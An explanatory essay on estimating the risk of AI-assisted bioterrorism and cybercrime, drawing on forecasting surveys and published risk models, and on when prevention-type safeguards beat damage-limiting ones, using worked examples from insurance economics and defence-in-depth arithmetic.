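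Two cuts of 80% are much easier to imagine than one of 96%, but they combine to 96% only if they are independent. Suppose the attackers who get past the preventive measures are also the most skilled, and choose viruses that existing treatments work poorly against. If the treatments then save only 60% of the people who would have died, expected deaths fall to 4,000 (0.2 × 0.4 × 50,000), twice the target.

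Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model and enter their own estimates. Their combined medians were close to Righetti's, with coaching raising the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft of the argument first, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

The six experts disagreed with the author about which step matters. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 with coaching, but then to 68,000 with virus discovery. If they are right, preventing AI from increasing the maximum possible harm matters far more than preventing it from coaching novices. One reviewer suggested that the rise from virus discovery might be smaller because a vaccine could come faster if the virus's genetic sequence were known from the start. Six people are too few to settle the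 matter, but their answers are a reason not to judge a model only by how much it helps beginners.

### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey of how far particular safeguards would reduce the risk. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, under different assumptions about AI.

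| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

One set of safeguards would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks. Under the other, major economies would require companies that make DNA and similar genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards cut the estimate from 1.25% (not 1.5%) to 0.4%, removing almost nine-tenths of the increase due to AI.

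The median estimate was slightly lower for a world in which half of non-experts can actually make influenza virus (1.25%) than for one in which an AI does well on a test (1.5%), even though the first should be far more dangerous. Respondents may have been reacting to more capable AI in general without distinguishing between the scenarios. The direction of the answers is therefore more believable than the difference between these two estimates.

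*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study behind the summary, reports that models had also already passed the test threshold, though the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The institute identified OpenAI's o3 as matching the virologists in April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate for 2028 should therefore have been 1.5% from the start. But people who expected AI to take years to reach the threshold may have overestimated what a high score would mean for a novice in a laboratory.

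The survey's baseline is twice Righetti's, which is reasonable because the survey covers every human-caused epidemic, including those caused by states. The two estimates are not independent, because Righetti used the survey's answers to choose some parameters. The survey also gives little information about severity, because it counts every epidemic above 100,000 deaths equally. A safeguard that reduced a death toll from 50 million to 1 million would not change the answer.

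### Nine models of cyberattack

Cybercrime is common, so models of its risks can start from real losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

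The team first estimated each factor with little or no AI. Estimators then judged how each one would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected losses.

To find what drove the increase, the team compared how many times larger each factor had become. Because the factors multiply together, the team used logarithms to calculate each one's share of the increase. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, doubles their chance of success and makes each attack 1.5 times as damaging, so that losses rise sixfold. Each doubling accounts for about 39% of the increase, and the extra damage per attack accounts for about 23%.

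No single factor dominated across the nine models. A factor that explained most of the change in one kind of attack could be unimportant in another or have the opposite effect. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, because the estimators expected constraints such as infrastructure and the risk of arrest to limit it. On this evidence, a government can't assume that AI-assisted cybercrime means only more attacks or only worse ones, and would have to choose safeguards separately for phishing, ransomware and attacks on infrastructure.

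However, human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts. When both groups assessed the ransomware model, their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total losses, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the other eight models have the same bias, they understate the growth in attacks and damage relative to the growth in success rates, and the share of the increase in risk attributed to each could change.

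Strangely, expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they predicted little change. These decreases look more like a flaw in the method than a real effect of AI.

The models may also miss the most severe attacks. Murray and colleagues asked for a range around the average damage, and people struggle to account for rare disasters when they estimate an average. The team suggests modelling extreme losses separately, and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount. A safeguard against severe attacks is meant to reduce that chance.

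### Multipliers for ways of releasing a model

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published a calculation of how harm from cybercrime depends on who can use a model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide this total among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add.

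For ransomware against large organisations, for example, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, and AI adds 10%, or 5,000. The added attempts succeed 60% of the time, a rate taken from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a practice network in six of ten tries. Each success costs $4 million, the same as without AI, so the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

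Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the developer's service. Six kinds of attack make up nearly all of this total, and they would still add about $55 billion if the added attempts succeeded only as often as attempts without AI. The increase in attempts therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the added harm. The team held the harm from each successful attack fixed, so the calculation can't show whether AI changes it.

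The estimate also leaves out the effect of AI on attacks that would have happened anyway. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, they would add $20 billion a year in harm, more than the new attempts do. The estimate also excludes any benefit defenders get from AI. If AI-assisted defences prevented half of the added harm from simpler attacks, such as phishing, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

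The team then multiplies the harm by a number for each way of releasing the model.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Customers who pass a strict check | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
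| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers covers a wide range because it depends on who the attacker is. An amateur will rarely pass a strict check, but a state can pose as a legitimate company, so the multiplier is 90 times higher for the most capable attackers.

These multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors", meaning their own unsourced guesses. Nobody measured how much filtering a model reduces harm, or whether open weights double it. If the true multiplier for open weights were 1.2, the added harm would be about $81 billion, and if it were 5, about $340 billion.

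The team compares its results with a threshold of $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from California's law. To stay below it, safeguards would have to reduce the harm to 1.5% of the $67.9 billion a year estimated for public access. The threshold matches the law only loosely, because California counts the damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes. In the table, vetted access stays comfortably below the threshold, but it would exceed it if its multipliers were too low by a factor of just over three.

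Even the measured part of the calculation is uncertain. The practice network gave a 60% success rate for attacks on a large network, but the team's second estimate, which multiplies the chances of the individual steps, is 8.4%. The team reports this gap but does not resolve it. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm from such attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

### Whether the numbers are too uncertain to use

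One can reasonably ask whether figures with errors this large are useful. The upper end of Righetti's range for coaching is about 250 times the lower end. Anterola and colleagues applied their own method to biology but declined to give a figure because they thought the evidence was too limited.

The proportional cut needed to undo the increase from coaching is less uncertain than the number of deaths, because much of the uncertainty is about things that AI does not change, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic even without its help. If Righetti's figures for this are ten times too high, expected deaths are really 200 in the baseline and 1,400 with coaching, but coaching still multiplies them by seven. The size of the cut still depends on Righetti's judgements about AI, including the doubling of attempts.

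A conclusion can also hold across the whole range of an input. The estimated harm from public access to a Mythos-level model stays above $1 billion a year whether cybercrime costs the world $100 billion or $1 trillion. Reversing that conclusion would take a far larger error than reversing the one about vetted access.

Leaving out numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. A developer that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it has written down a figure. Words such as "significant" let people agree on a sentence while disagreeing about how great the danger is. Righetti's reviewers could see that they differed over virus discovery because they had to enter numbers. Murray and colleagues argue for publishing uncertain estimates because experts can then find exactly where they disagree.

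Numbers also make it possible to set limits and check predictions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites American aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. It adds that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and losses stayed flat, people would know to review the model. But there is far less data on AI misuse than on aviation. Even if coaching had raised the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.05%, there would be a 90% chance of a decade without one, so ten quiet years would prove very little. In cyber, the $67.9 billion would be hard to detect because it is only about 14% of the baseline, which is uncertain by a factor of ten.

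The objection is right about decisions that depend on small differences in the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now, and a company that wanted to release a model could easily choose multipliers that gave the answer it preferred. For vetted access, measuring how well the checks work would be more useful than refining the guess. Auditors could send test applicants with invented harmful aims through a developer's checks and count how many got in. If 2% did, and real attackers who got in could then use the model as freely as the public, the added harm would be about $1.4 billion a year and vetted access would miss the $1 billion target.

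## When each kind of safeguard is the better choice

If two safeguards cost the same, and one halves the number of successful attacks while the other halves the harm from each, expected harm gives no reason to prefer either. This is because expected harm is the number of attempted attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the harm from each success (N × P × h). Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg apply the same arithmetic in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* to dangers that must get past three barriers before they kill everyone, and conclude that planners should compare proportional cuts, not absolute ones. For example, lowering an attack's chance of success by ten percentage points halves expected harm if the chance was 20%, but reduces it by only an eighth if the chance was 80%.

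In practice, the two kinds of safeguard are rarely this evenly matched. People may care about the worst outcome as well as the average, and two safeguards that are both expected to achieve a 50% cut can differ widely in their actual effect once attackers respond.

### The spread of outcomes

If there is a 1% chance of losing 100, in any unit, the average loss is 1. A safeguard that halves either the loss or the chance lowers the average to 0.5, but halving the loss reduces the variance more. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around the average. Here it falls from 99 to about 25 if the loss halves, and to about 50 if the chance halves. For a loss L with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)L², so halving L divides it by four, while halving a small p roughly halves it.

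A risk-averse person prefers a sure loss to a gamble with the same average loss. In the model by Lohse and colleagues, greater risk aversion always increases spending on making losses smaller, but not necessarily on making them less likely. Dionne and Eeckhoudt had already shown this for individuals in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984).

Suppose someone has a 10% chance of losing $100 and can spend $5 to halve either the loss or the chance of it.

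| Choice | Cost if the loss doesn't happen | Cost if it does | Chance of the loss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $100 | 10% | $10 |
| Halve the loss | $5 | $55 | 10% | $10 |
| Halve the chance | $5 | $105 | 5% | $10 |

Every risk-averse person likes halving the loss, because it brings the good and bad outcomes closer together. Halving the chance of a loss makes the bad outcome rarer but slightly worse, because someone who still loses the $100 has also spent $5. A person who mainly fears the worst outcome may therefore prefer to keep the $5.

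The better choice also depends on how likely the loss is. *Paying to Improve Your Chances* (McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1991) shows that for any two people there is a critical probability of loss below which the more risk-averse person spends more on prevention too. Above that probability, she spends less, because prevention then resembles buying a lottery ticket.

The critical probability depends on the two people and on how much they could lose. When one is indifferent to risk and the other's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth (a common assumption in economics), McGuire and colleagues' formula gives a critical probability of about 39% for a loss of half their wealth, but under 4% for a loss of 99%.

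Catastrophic misuse is probably rare enough that a more cautious government would want more prevention as well. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at about 1% even with AI coaching. A government also has less reason than the person in the table to worry about spending money on prevention that fails. If it spends $1 billion and still suffers a $1 trillion pandemic, its total loss is only 0.1% larger. Risk aversion is therefore a weak argument against preventing disasters on this scale. It is a better argument for damage limitation, which leaves a narrower range of outcomes than prevention does for the same reduction in average loss.

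These results mostly come from models in which people pay for a safeguard and benefit from it at the same time, but a real safeguard has to exist before the attack. Huber (2021), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, puts the payment and the benefit in separate periods and finds the same pattern. People who are more risk-averse always spend more on reducing the loss, and they spend more on prevention if the loss is unlikely enough.

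### When nobody knows the odds

Nobody knows the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, and many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. They would rather bet on a 50% chance than on one that could equally well be 25% or 75%, although the average is the same. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) finds that, under fairly standard assumptions, this dislike increases spending on reducing the loss. The same dislike decreases spending on prevention if the measure lowers every possible probability by the same number of percentage points.

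People who dislike unknown odds act as if the loss were more likely than their best estimate. If the chance is either 1% or 3%, they might act as if it were 2.5% instead of the average, 2%. They then value limiting the damage more, because they expect to need it more often. A measure that always cuts the chance of the loss by half a percentage point seems no more valuable than before, but paying for it hurts more, because they think they are more likely to suffer the loss and need the money they spent.

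By contrast, a filter that blocks half of all attempts lowers the chance of harm by half a percentage point if that chance is 1%, and by one and a half points if it is 3%, so it does the most good when the danger is greatest. Alary and colleagues note that another economist, Snow, found the opposite result for proportional cuts like this, with dislike of unknown odds increasing spending on prevention. Most safeguards on AI models probably resemble the filter more than the fixed half-point cut. Uncertainty about the odds is therefore a good reason to limit damage, but not much of a reason to cut back on filters.

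### Whether the cap will hold

Limiting damage lowers the variance of losses only if the limit works reliably. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of losing 100, if a safeguard removed the whole loss half of the time and did nothing the other half, the average loss would still be 0.5. But there would be a 0.5% chance of losing 100, the same as with a filter that halved the chance of the loss. The variance would be about 50 in both cases, compared with about 25 for a safeguard that always halved the loss.

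In *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, Li and Peter (2018) prove a general version of this. If a safeguard's effect becomes less certain but stays the same on average, a risk-averse person will pay less for it if it reduces the size of a loss, but the same amount if it reduces the probability. For example, a filter that is equally likely to leave a 0.2% or a 0.8% chance of a loss leaves an overall chance of 0.5%, the same as a filter that is certain to leave 0.5%.

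Courbage and colleagues describe research in which more risk-averse buyers do not always spend more on damage limitation when it is unreliable, because the worst outcome is to pay for the safeguard and still suffer the full loss. They add that such a safeguard is only really tested when a loss occurs. Filters have a practical advantage here because testers and real attackers probe them every day. Some damage limitation can be rehearsed, such as restoring a company's backups, but a government cannot fully rehearse its response to a virus that does not exist yet.

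### One success or many

The number of attempts can matter even more. If attackers make 1,000 independent attempts and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996%. Halving the success rate per attempt lowers this only to 99.3%. With ten attempts, halving the rate lowers the chance of at least one success from 9.6% to 4.9%.

Whether this is a problem depends on how the harms combine. If each success is a separate fraud, 1,000 attempts lead to about ten frauds before the improvement and five after it, so victims lose half as much. But if the first success starts a pandemic and later ones add little, five successes are almost as bad as ten.

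| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, before → after | Cut in expected harm if harms add up | Cut if only the first success does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% → 4.9% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 63% → 39% | 50% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% → 99.3% | 50% | 0.7% |

Halving the harm from a successful attempt would cut expected harm by 50% in every case. The row for 100 attempts also applies to a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year for a century. Halving that yearly chance still leaves a 39% chance that the disaster happens during the century.

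Prevention can work against many attempts, but only if it is very strong. If each of 1,000 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, a safeguard would have to cut that rate about 95-fold to bring the chance of any success down to 10%. An access check could achieve the same by reducing the number of attempts to about ten.

The table assumes that attempts are independent. If they all rely on the same jailbreak, they behave more like a single attempt, so halving the chance that the jailbreak exists could roughly halve the chance of disaster.

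Prevention keeps most of its value in biology, because few people both want to cause an epidemic and have a realistic chance of succeeding. It also keeps its value against ordinary cybercrime. Attempts are very common there, but the total harm is mostly the sum of the losses from each attack, so every attack prevented reduces it. Prevention is much weaker against an attack that many people can try and that needs to work only once, such as releasing malware that spreads by itself. Against such an attack, dividing networks into separate parts may help more than another small improvement in filters.

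### How much of the harm is in the worst cases

A cap is most valuable when a few events cause most of the harm. Researchers often describe such harms with a *Pareto distribution*. If the smallest possible harm is 1, the chance that an event causes harm greater than x is x^−α. Extreme events are more common when α is lower. For any α above 1, a hard cap at 100 removes a fraction 100^(1−α)/α of expected harm.

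| Exponent | Average harm without a cap | Events that would exceed 100 | Expected harm that the cap removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 in 250 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% |

At an exponent of 1.2, the cap removes a third of expected harm even though it affects only one event in 250. At an exponent of 3, it removes almost nothing. Halving the number of events would remove half of expected harm in every row, so it is better than this cap in every row if average harm is the only criterion. To match it at an exponent of 1.2, the cap would have to be about 13 instead of 100.

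The comparison changes if extreme events are common enough. At an exponent of 1 or less, the average harm is infinite, and halving it leaves it infinite. A cap at 100 makes the average finite; for an exponent of 1, it is about 5.6. Real harm has an upper limit, if only because the number of people is finite, but with an exponent this low the largest possible events would still account for much of the expected harm. Someone choosing between safeguards would then need to know whether the cap still works in those events.

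Past losses are a poor guide to the value of a cap. Even at an exponent of 1.2, there is a 67% chance that none of the last 100 incidents exceeded a cap of 100 units of harm. In that case, a company that judged the cap by those incidents would conclude that it was useless, even though the cap would remove a third of the expected harm from future incidents.

### What attackers do next

Prevention achieves less if attackers can switch to another route. Suppose a developer's filter stops 50 of 100 attacks that would have succeeded, but 30 of the 50 blocked attackers then succeed with a different model. The filter has prevented only 20 attacks.

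Damage limitation works whichever model the attacker used, but attackers can work around it. If a treatment would halve the deaths from an attack, but 40% of attackers learn which virus it works against and choose another, it prevents only 30% of deaths. Attackers' ability to switch therefore favours safeguards that cover many of their options, which aren't always the ones that limit damage. Examples include protective equipment that works against most airborne diseases and a rule that makes every DNA supplier screen its orders.

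The people who need protection also respond to each other. Courbage and colleagues describe a model in which each person's precautions also protect others, as when an infection can spread from one company's computers to its partners'. If the companies can't coordinate, each spends too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to others and it could still catch the infection from a careless partner. This problem affects backups less, since a company benefits from being able to restore its own files whatever its partners do.

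Insurance pays for some of the losses that backups would reduce, so an insured company has less reason to keep backups. Insurance can either weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to prevent break-ins. An insured company loses less when someone breaks in, but its insurer may charge it less if it installs security fixes promptly.

### What legitimate users pay

Filters waste honest users' time every day by blocking some harmless requests. If a service receives 20 billion harmless requests a year and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, it blocks 10 million. If each of these blocks wastes $3 of a user's time, the filter costs users $30 million a year. If misuse would otherwise do $100 million of harm a year and the filter halves it, the filter has a net benefit of $20 million. But if each block wastes $6 of time, the filter costs users $60 million, which is more than the $50 million of harm it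 prevents.

The filter's cost depends on the number of honest users, and its benefit depends on the number of attackers. If misuse became half as common, the filter would save $25 million a year but still cost $30 million at the lower price. A developer can improve this balance by applying strict filters only to the small share of requests that could do great harm.

Some measures that limit damage cost little until there is an attack. An emergency response that costs $1 billion and is needed once a century costs an average of $10 million a year. Other measures are a constant burden. Stockpiles expire, and barriers inside a network slow down staff every day. A hard cap on payments by an AI agent also stops honest customers from paying more when they want to. Neither kind of safeguard is always easier on legitimate users, so expense and inconvenience have to be compared case by case.

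### How long a safeguard lasts

Restrictions on a model become less useful as unrestricted models gain similar abilities. Suppose misuse would cause $100 million of harm a year and a filter prevents half of it at first. Each year, half of the attackers the filter would have stopped find an unrestricted model. A vaccine programme prevents only 30% of the harm but remains just as effective over time.

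| Year | Harm prevented by the filter | Harm prevented by the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | $30 million |
| 4 | $6.3 million | $30 million |
| 5 | $3.1 million | $30 million |
| Total | $97 million | $150 million |

The vaccine prevents more harm than the filter in the second year, and its total is higher by the end of the third. But if it took three years to develop, it would prevent only $60 million of harm in the first five years, and the filter would be the better choice over that period. Over ten years the vaccine would again prevent much more harm, unless attackers designed viruses that it does not protect against. This is a reason to use filters while slower defences are being developed, and both sides of the dispute over resilience can accept it.

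Temporary prevention has the advantage of being reversible, whereas a developer cannot recall open weights. Courbage and colleagues explain the value of waiting with a simple example, adapted here to AI. Suppose releasing a model's weights now brings $1 billion of immediate benefit, and the later effects are equally likely to be a gain or a loss of $3 billion. Releasing now is worth $1 billion on average. If the developer can instead wait until it knows the later effects, and release only if they are good, it gives up the immediate benefit but gains $1.5 billion on average.

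Waiting is worthwhile here only because the developer will learn something. If it learned nothing, it would give up $1 billion without any benefit. The result is also less clear-cut when the current decision affects the size of the later risk, as it may with AI.

### Harms that nobody can cap

Some harms are too fast or too large for any response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish dangers by how large the damage already is when people can first react. An epidemic starts small, so an early response can greatly limit the damage. An asteroid strike has global effects almost at once, so only prevention and advance preparation can help. Other dangers grow in one or two big steps, so there are few chances to intervene, but each is valuable. For example, if a compromised software supplier sends updates to thousands of companies, stopping one update could protect them all.

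A response to AI misuse can limit some harms but not others. It can contain a slow-spreading disease, but it can't make people forget a published weapon design or bring back those who die in the first hours of an attack. When a response can do little, halving the remaining harm may be impossible at any price, and only preventing the attack can make a large difference.

Prevention also saves the cost of responding. Suppose every outbreak, whatever its size, costs $5 billion in travel restrictions and emergency measures and does another $10 billion of harm. Halving the harm saves $5 billion per outbreak, or a third of the total, while halving the number of outbreaks saves half.

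Limiting damage could lead to more attacks. If a bank limits how much can be stolen in each theft, thieves may attempt more thefts, and the police may take less interest in each one. Defenders may also relax their other precautions when they expect losses to be small. Halving the harm from each successful attack does not reduce total harm if the number of successful attacks doubles.

How attackers respond probably depends on what they want. A thief can make up for a limit on each theft by stealing more often, but RAND's analysts suggest that preparing for pandemics may discourage attacks. The worry about more attempts therefore applies most to fraud and other cybercrime, where attacks are easy to repeat, and is a much weaker argument against preparing for pandemics.

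### Several layers or one strong one

Someone with enough money doesn't have to choose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three of their layers. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. If the attack is the top event, the first layer reduces likelihood and the other two limit damage. The chance of extinction is

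p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Their argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose that in each of two layers, the first halving of risk costs $1 million, the second $2 million and the third $4 million. A planner with $6 million can buy two halvings in each layer, leaving one-sixteenth of the original risk. Spending it all on one layer would leave more than an eighth, because the first two halvings cost $3 million and the remaining $3 million is not enough for a third halving.

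Separate layers also protect against hidden flaws. A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks lets 1% through, as do two layered safeguards that each stop 90%. But if each safeguard has a 10% chance of having a flaw that makes it useless, the single strong one lets through 10.9% on average. The two weaker ones let through only 3.6% if their flaws are independent, but 10.9% if one flaw would disable both. A filter and a stockpile of protective equipment are less likely to share a flaw than two filters trained on the same examples, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of safeguard.

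Balancing spending between the two kinds of safeguard can be a poor strategy when the budget is small. If the first halving of expected harm costs $1 million through better filters and $4 million through vaccines, someone with $3 million should spend it all on filters. Balancing is also a poor strategy when returns don't diminish. If every halving costs $1 million with one kind of safeguard and $2 million with the other, the cheaper kind should get all the money, however large the budget.

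Another exception is a layer that is almost certain to fail and very hard to improve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of responding to a large asteroid strike, and advise spending on prevention and resilience instead. Similarly, if an intruder can copy a hospital's patient records within minutes, faster detection that still comes too late would waste money. The hospital would do better to keep intruders out and store fewer records.

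Layers can also interfere with each other. Travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment. If the restrictions cut infections by half but the delay makes each infection 50% more deadly, deaths fall by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such effects.

Finally, the right balance depends on which harms we want to reduce. Suppose a successful attack kills 1 million people, but one in ten such attacks spreads worldwide and kills 10 million instead. Halving the number of attacks and halving the chance that one spreads would both halve the risk of a worldwide disaster. But the first would cut expected deaths by 50%, and the second by only about 24%, because every successful attack would still kill at least 1 million people. A government that wants to save as many lives as possible should therefore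 put more into prevention than one that cares only about avoiding the worst disaster.
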